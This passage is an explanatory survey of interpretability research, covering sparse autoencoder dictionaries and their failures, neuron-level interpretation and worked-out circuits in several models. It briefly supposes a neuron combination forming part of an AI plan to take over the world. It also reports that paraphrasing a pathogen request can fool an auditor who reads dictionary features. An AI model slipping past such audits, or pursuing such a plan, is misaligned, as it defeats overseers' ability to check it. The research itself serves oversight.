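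A member of the team rated neurons and dictionary entries on a 14-point scale without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median entry scored 12. The researchers also measured how much of the layer's contribution survived when they replaced its activations with the copies:

share recovered = (L_removed − L_copied) / (L_removed − L_original)

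The L terms are the model's average prediction error, or loss, with the MLP layer switched off, with the copies in its place, and with the layer intact. The share was 79 percent. Anthropic concluded that the next obstacle to understanding large models was engineering rather than science. That was optimistic, since about a fifth of the contribution of one layer in a tiny model was still missing.

In May 2024, Anthropic published dictionaries for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Many entries responded to the same thing in several languages and in images. The best-known entry was for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers fixed its strength at ten times the highest value they had observed and asked the model about its physical form. The normal model had answered that it was an AI without a body. The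 altered model replied that it was the bridge and described its orange colour and its towers, in an exchange that Jorion (2024) reproduces on his blog. According to *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024), Anthropic let the public talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude for a day, and it mentioned the bridge in its answer to any question.

This is steering with a direction taken from the dictionary instead of from labelled prompts. It shows that the model responds to the direction, but the researchers chose a striking example, and in the later AxBench comparison, sparse autoencoder entries steered worse than most other methods. Looking at entries nobody picked is a better check on the dictionary as a whole. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* noted that Anthropic's online catalogue includes 1,000 random entries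 from each dictionary.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. Leo Gao and colleagues trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, using the rule that keeps only the k largest strengths. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's copies, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

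### The part no dictionary has captured

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. About 65 percent of that dictionary's 34 million entries were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working entries.

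In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with random vectors that were just as far from the originals as the autoencoder's copies. The random vectors changed the model's predictions much less than the copies did, so the autoencoder's errors tend to be in directions that matter to the model.

Later that year, Josh Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations. Larger dictionaries mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones. The predictable half might consist of features that a bigger or better dictionary could include. The rest may be of a different kind, and they suggested that it could behave differently as dictionaries grow. Researchers call all of this error "dark matter", a comparison that goes back to Chris Olah. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that much of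 the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". So far, the measurements support the weaker claim that present dictionaries leave out a substantial part of what a network represents.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary's entries depend on its size. In the one-layer model, a small dictionary had one entry for base64 text, while a larger one had three, one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. It isn't necessarily a fault, since the larger dictionary may just give more detail, like a map that shows a town's streets. But no dictionary size is obviously right, so the number of entries is weak evidence of how many features the network has.

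Absorption is a worse problem, which David Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024 in dictionaries for Google's open model Gemma 2 and other models. For example, an entry that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" was active for most such words, but not for a few, such as "short". A more specific entry for "short" contained the information about the first letter instead.

The training objective encourages this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "the word is 'short'" as directions p and q, at right angles and each of length 1, and both are active with strength 1. An autoencoder that has a separate entry for each is penalised for a total strength of 2. If it instead learns one entry along p + q, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, it copies the same activation exactly with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the combined entry because it is just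 as accurate and has a smaller penalty. The general entry for "starts with S" then does not activate on "short", although the network still represents the first letter there.

Reading the passages that activate the general entry won't reveal the problem, since all of them do contain words that start with S. Finding the words it misses requires a list of S-words to compare against, which the dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary. An entry that seems to mean "deception" may likewise fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own entry.

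### Whether the entries belong to the network

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in January 2025 that two dictionaries with about 131,000 entries each, trained on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their entries. If the entries were a complete list of the layer's features, the two dictionaries should have matched.

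If every dictionary entry were a real feature, a 30 percent overlap could mean that each dictionary is a random sample from a much longer list of features. That list would contain about 440,000 features (131,000 divided by 0.3), and more if some features are easier to find than others. But not every entry is a real feature, because absorption produces entries that are mixtures.

Experiments on untrained transformers give a stronger reason for doubt. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got scores similar to those for trained models, both for how closely the copies matched the original activity and for how well a language model could explain the entries. This may be because text already contains many overlapping features, which random layers largely preserve. For example, even a random network gives "snake" and "table" different vectors, so an autoencoder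 can find an entry for "snake" that a language model can easily label.

The researchers add that some entries in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual average scores don't distinguish these from entries that merely reflect the text. Probing has a similar problem, but researchers who use it had long compared their results with those from a random network. In the Othello experiments, the trained model did far better than the random one, whereas the average scores for dictionaries showed no such gap.

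Ladner and Althoff (September 2026) reported in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that even a small change of wording can replace many of the most active entries. They used dictionaries that other researchers had published for five language models. For each test sentence, they compared the 20 most active entries before and after a change meant to preserve its meaning. They divided the number of entries in both lists by the number in either, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. The table gives averages across layers for the sparse autoencoders.

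| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

A score of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 entries stayed on the list, and 0.78 means 17 or 18. Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a sentence about culturing a pathogen. The most active entries concern pathogens at first, but describe workplace culture after the sentence is paraphrased. An auditor who read only the entries would let the request through.

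The table mixes errors in the dictionary with changes in the model itself. A synonym often has a slightly different meaning, and some entries ought to respond to that. Replacing a single word also changed the model's own prediction of the next token in 21 percent of cases. Changes in the model may therefore be a large part of why GPT-2's scores are low.

To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff used software that proves limits on how much a dictionary's copy can differ from the original for any input in a small region. They then retrained GPT-2's dictionary to take such limits into account, which reduced the proven maximum error by about 90 percent. Even so, they could prove only that 2 or 3 of the top 20 entries would remain after a change of wording. Since the dictionary now matched the model much more closely, they reasonably attribute much of the remaining instability to the model.

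*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how optimism about these dictionaries had faded by 2024 and 2025. Entries that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. The dictionaries also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. They are still useful for suggesting what a network might represent, but none is a reliable inventory.

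### The return to neurons

A dictionary also does not explain what any particular neuron did, however accurate the dictionary is. It can describe a layer's combined activity, but the layer computes with neurons. This limitation matters more because neurons can be useful for interpretation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's activity with as few active units as sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

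Cammarata's essay went further. He had helped make the case against treating neurons as the meaningful parts, both in the GPT-4 project and in a 2020 paper with Olah on InceptionV1, an image recognition network from Google. The best-known example in that paper was a neuron that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* identifies it as neuron 4e:55. After seeing the neuron's images hundreds of times, Cammarata spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common and decided it was a V shape.

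This reading does well when tested on other images. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron ignores the face of a dobermann, so it isn't simply an animal detector. The "cats or cars" reading would not have predicted any of this. However, in a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. A later layer that uses the neuron to recognise cats still has to rule out cars some other way.

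Cammarata also withdraws the example that first introduced superposition. In 2020, he and Olah had described a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, from which later layers could supposedly recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he has never seen another circuit of the kind. He thinks neurons group similar things and come to respond to a wider range of them during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one language model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

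He blames InceptionV1's messy later layers on its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in versions he trained with more recent architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data. He also varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had a neuron for each kind, but they did not mix unrelated things.

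This is good evidence against the idea that a network always packs unrelated features together when it has more features than neurons. The toy networks that formed pentagons did pack unrelated features together, but their artificial features were independent of one another, so they had no similar features to group. Real images have many similar features. Still, the case for superposition does not depend on one image network, and InceptionV1's neurons do not cover everything the network represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered. It also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

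### Two ways to count readable neurons

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a smooth version of the ReLU. This product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata examines each pole separately. He estimates that 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

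He also went back to GPT-2 XL and, according to the Hindustan Times article, now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with 1.7 percent in 2023. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 4 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the difference, but the two percentages measure different things.

The 2023 test required GPT-4 to estimate a neuron's activation token by token, and a neuron with a single clear meaning could easily fail it. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on 10 of 100 tokens, and GPT-4, using a description of the neuron, picks 20 tokens, including all 10 correct ones. The correlation is 0.67, just below the threshold. But a neuron with two unrelated meanings could pass if the description mentioned both. The new count depends on whether a neuron's activations, mainly the strong ones, have one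 main job, and the researcher has to decide what counts as one job.

An earlier result shows how much the criterion matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises 2022 experiments in which people quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35 percent of the neurons they looked at in ordinary models, and for 60 percent in models with a different non-linear function.

| Model | What a neuron had to do to count | Share |
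|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Have a description whose simulated activations correlate above 0.7 with the real ones | 1.7% |
| Ordinary transformers, 2022 | Suggest a clear hypothesis to a person quickly | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Have one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Have one main job at a given pole | about 90% |

The final figure of 90 percent is also higher because it counts poles rather than neurons. If the two poles of each neuron were independent, 81 percent of neurons would have a single main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the work but pointed out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata himself says the exact number depends on the thresholds and that readers should not rely much on a single score.

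Better tools account for part of the change. For example, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses and the Bengali text also contained "pr" words once decoded and translated. In 2023, GPT-4 had to propose an explanation from a handful of passages. AI agents can now run experiments on a neuron and revise their hypothesis when it fails.

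### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting, but IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as saying it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Almost any set of passages has a common theme if the idea of what belongs together is flexible enough. Christopher Potts was harsher, saying the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

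Cammarata replies in the essay that why several things share a neuron matters more than how many do. If the network groups them because they are similar in a way that matters to its computation, a researcher can hope to learn the reason, whereas an arbitrary grouping has no reason to find. The distinction is sensible, but it needs a test that doesn't depend on someone's sense of what is similar.

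In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, provided several such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model in which only some of the neurons run for each token. For each neuron they studied, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by role, rather than asking whether the passages that activate it look alike. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

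They also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and checked what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, which undid 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

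These results largely answer the objection that the labels are arbitrary, at least for strong activations. The researchers concede that some neurons are polysemantic. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that the model's performance depends mostly on strong activations. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so weak activations could still be decisive in rare cases.

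*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion by examining neurons' outputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description based on those inputs had not mentioned the name.

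Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than showing that each neuron has one meaning overall, because a neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier measurements had suggested that the directions for concepts change from layer to layer, which would make a neuron's effects much harder to follow.

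None of these results removes Nanda's other worry, reported in the Hindustan Times article, that it will be hard to guarantee a full picture of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. In the XOR network, too, h₁ and h₂ have simple meanings, but only their combination gives the answer. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a behaviour may depend on hundreds of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

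Cammarata thinks that a network's size may help researchers understand it. Larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers explain limits the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it, as in a crossword. Understanding the whole network might then be easier than picking out one concept, such as deception. He calls the strongest form of this idea highly speculative. So far, researchers have used this approach on small parts of networks. They also have no list of all the combinations of neurons that matter, unlike crossword solvers, who know how many squares they have to fill.

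Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor*. His estimate is thousands of times smaller than Cammarata's 90 percent, but the two need not conflict. Someone could label every neuron and still not understand what the network is doing, just as someone can look up every word of a foreign sentence and still not know what it means.

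## Computations that have been worked out in detail

In early 2023, researchers worked out almost completely how a small transformer does one kind of arithmetic. Researchers have explained only some narrow behaviours of language models, and less completely.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, like the days of the week. If Sunday is day 0 and Saturday is day 6, four days after Friday is 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps around to 2, or Tuesday. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add in this way with 113 in place of 7. It soon memorised the answers they gave it for 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers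 call grokking.

The network had evidently found a rule, and the researchers worked it out from the weights. The network begins by looking up each number's position on a circle. For the number a, the position is

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number, the frequency, that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. The attention and MLP layers then combine the positions of a and b:

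cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

These are standard trigonometric identities, and they give the position of the sum. The wrapping happens by itself, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

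The final scoring is linear, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers for each c, which the network can store as weights. The hidden layer also has directions for cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. But a network can't compute those two values from the positions of a and b with a linear formula, because it has to multiply. As with XOR, perfect probes for the inputs and the result would not have revealed the multiplication.

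For 5 + 4 modulo 7, there are three frequencies that give different scores:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the right answer, 2, the highest score, but a single frequency puts it only 0.38 ahead of the next-highest answers. Modulo 113, the lead from one frequency shrinks to about 0.0015. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which give high scores to different wrong answers. For example, the answers 8 away from the correct one score 0.998 with k = 14, almost as much as the correct one, but −0.99 with k = 35.

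### Testing the account of modular addition

Nanda and colleagues found signs of this method throughout the network. The matrix that turns the hidden neurons into answer scores is built almost entirely from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosine formulas explains 95 percent of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely follow a formula made of products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

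They then changed the network to test whether it depends on these patterns. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores hurt performance a lot, while removing any other frequency did not hurt it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. When they removed only the ten directions from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

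The part of the network that the explanation leaves out slightly harms the network's performance. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all. This is close to a complete account of a trained network, though it gives no formula for 79 neurons, and its formulas for the others describe what they output but not how a ReLU produces it.

The researchers also measured the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network. They found that the circuit started to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before the score on new pairs jumped. The circuit developed gradually, and the jump came at the end of that process, when weight decay, a training rule that pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers.

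### Networks that learn another method

Later the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which they named the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on a circle but took the midpoint between the two positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The scores in this method are

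|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7 with k = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2, and the Clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three. A Clock network with three circles still got every answer right.

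The design of the network largely determines which method it learns. The Clock has to multiply, which attention makes possible. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the researchers gradually weakened attention, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza at a fairly sharp point. In one network without adjustable attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores for an isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. The Clock formula still fit fairly well because the two formulas differ only by the extra factor.

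Many networks used neither method. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had the numbers on circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent for those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test of circularity, so some of the others may have used slightly distorted circles. But some had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the researchers did not explain. An explanation of one network therefore may not hold for another, even if both were trained on the same task and solve it perfectly.

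This variety may be partly superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Earlier work had also found that networks seemed to need every frequency to multiply modulo a prime, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the researchers' choice of coordinates, which had also made the Othello board's simple representation look complicated. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying them only requires adding the exponents, which wrap around at 6. The sum 5 + 4 = 9 wraps around to 3, and 3³ = 27, which is 6 modulo 7, the same as 5 × 4 = 20. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies and adds on a circle, as networks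 do for modular addition.

### How GPT-2 finds the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Makelov and colleagues later used the same kind of sentence in their patching experiments. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, does this. They generated test sentences from 15 templates and compared the model's raw scores for the two names. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

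A simple method would be to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers found 26 heads that do roughly this:

| Type of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Starting from the second "John", finds the first one and passes on its position |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction | Uses that copy to find the first "John" by another route |
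| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are switched off |

Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a more selective form of activation patching, to find these heads. They prepared a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then replaced one head's output with its output from the second version, only along chosen routes through the network, and measured how much the right name's lead shrank.

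The researchers worked backwards from the answer. Only a few heads in the last layers had a strong direct effect on it, and the helpful ones, called name movers, gave "Mary" 59 percent of their attention on average. To check that name movers copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated each one's output for other names. The correct name was among the top five results more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching the routes into the name movers led to four S-inhibition heads, and patching the routes into those led to the heads that detect the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more.

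Switching off all the name movers reduced the lead by only 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. The researchers guessed that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Someone who had judged the name movers by switching them off would have concluded that they barely matter.

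The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra mention of John instead, it did so 0.4 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found such examples without the circuit.

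### What the 87 percent means

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The right name kept 87 percent of its lead. This faithfulness score doesn't assess the MLP layers, which stayed on throughout. The model can't do the task without them, but the researchers did not investigate what they contribute.

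A circuit can also score well while missing relevant parts. If a model does the same job in two places, a circuit with only one of them will score perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of 3.09 between them, or 87 percent of the full model's original lead. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model's lead more closely than the larger circuit did (it was off by 0.1 rather than 0.46), but it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

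Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the test. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, the circuit for names typically scored well above 100 percent, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they replaced outputs with ones from another sentence instead of with an average.

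The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model gives the right name a lead of 4 in one sentence and 1 in another, and the circuit gives it a lead of 2 in both. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.5 = 80 percent. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with some in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not in many individual sentences.

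Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because each test measures something slightly different. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer they had compiled from a program, so they knew its true algorithm. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its values with those from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. In GPT-2's case, replacing outputs with averages preserves the information that some name should come next, so the circuit explains why the model ranks Mary above John but not why it predicts a name.

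*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. As the researchers added more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly toward 1. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of understanding, and the prediction about the second Mary is probably better evidence for the explanation than the 87 percent score.

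### From GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 Small was tiny even by the standards of 2023. That July, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions with the answers marked A to D. Chinchilla answered 68 percent of these correctly by letter. A version with a tenth of the parameters scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing, but did somewhat better when scored on the text of the answers, so only the large model could match an answer to its letter.

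Despite the model's size, the methods for finding the important parts worked well for the last stage of the computation. From more than 5,000 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, the researchers picked out 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together made up 80 percent of the positive direct contributions to the right letter. Patching all 45 at once from a question with a different correct letter recovered most of the model's performance on that question.

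Explaining what the parts did was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. A head finds that letter by comparing a query, a vector that encodes what to attend to, with a key at each letter. The researchers could reduce both to three dimensions without hurting performance, and in that space the keys for A, B, C and D sit near the four corners of a tetrahedron. An obvious guess is that the keys mean "first item", "second item" and so on, regardless of the labels.

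To test this guess, Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P. The three-dimensional version then recovered only a third to a half of the performance. When they used numbers, the model itself did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads appear to combine a general feature for an item's place in a list with something specific to the usual four letters. The researchers described the heads' behaviour in a few lines of pseudocode, but they warn that its variable names are only approximately correct and may not predict what happens with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

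The study also covered only how Chinchilla converts an answer into a letter. Most people would want to know how the model works out which answer is true, and the study did not examine that. Even for the conversion, the researchers had no satisfying explanation for some results, such as why the two heads or MLPs with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects overall.

### The problem of handwritten digits

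Researchers moved on to language models before they had explained all the simple networks. In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) noted that, to the team's knowledge, no one had a mechanistic account of how even very simple networks recognise handwritten digits. MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, is often the first exercise in a machine learning course. A network with no hidden layer is easy to explain, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. In a network with a hidden layer, the hidden neurons "appear inscrutable".

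The team had trained sparse autoencoders on networks with 16 to 64 neurons per layer and found entries for different ways of drawing each digit. These entries looked sensible, but they might have been just groups of similar images. Reproducing the activations accurately required either many active entries per image or nearly as many entries as images. The researchers wondered whether superposition caused this or whether small networks don't form clear concepts.

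There has been progress since then, mainly for networks with a different non-linear step. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the ReLU with a multiplication: each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. The score for each digit is then exactly

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where x is the image, each v is a pattern of pixels and each λ says how strongly that pattern counts for or against the digit. Such a network can compute XOR with a single pattern, because (a − b)² is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is on and 0 otherwise.

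The formula comes directly from the weights and describes the network exactly. It is also short in practice, because a handful of patterns per digit almost matches the network's accuracy. The most important patterns for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to its lower part. Patterns that count against a digit are somewhat harder to interpret. Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which a network labels images by a secret rule. They found from the weights that the rule was whether the image resembles one particular drawing of a 1 or its negative. They acknowledge that their method does not work on the network's original design, so they had to retrain it with multiplications.

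For ordinary networks, *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the quadratic formula that best approximates a network with one hidden layer. On MNIST, such formulas explained well over 95 percent of the variation in the outputs. The researchers used patterns from the formulas to design small changes to images that made the original ReLU network misclassify them, so the approximation captures much of what that network relies on. The few percent it misses could still determine how the network treats an unusual image. Together, the two results answer much of Anthropic's complaint, though neither exactly describes the ordinary networks that prompted it.

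### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

A circuit like the one for names describes how a model handles a whole class of sentences. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which instead trace a single answer back through the features that contributed to it. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take a layer's input and predict its output. Anthropic had tried transcoders by January 2024 and noted that they make circuits much easier to trace, because each feature's input and output weights connect directly to the other layers. Arora and colleagues point out that learned features only approximate the original model and leave error terms that nobody can interpret. Splitting and absorption can also affect these features, as they do in sparse autoencoders.

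Arora and colleagues traced answers through the model's own neurons instead, which avoids both problems. For each input, they make a temporary replacement model in which every non-linear step becomes a linear one that gives the same result for that input. In the XOR network with both bits on, both ReLUs are active, so the replacement is 2 − a − b. Each neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its effect on the output: 2 for h₁ and −2 for h₂, which add up to the correct answer, 0. The graph explains the answer for this input but may not hold for others. With both bits off, the same replacement would give 2 instead of 0.

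Their method also keeps attention fixed at its values for the given input. A graph can therefore show what information an attention head passed on, but not why the head attended where it did. In the circuit for names, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where other heads attend, so such a graph would miss their main contribution.

The best-known example is the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", which takes two steps to answer. Anthropic's researchers had found separate features for the intermediate step, Texas, and the answer, Austin. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different method. It selected 257 neurons that contributed strongly, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, which stood for "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and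 "say Austin", the same categories that Anthropic had found.

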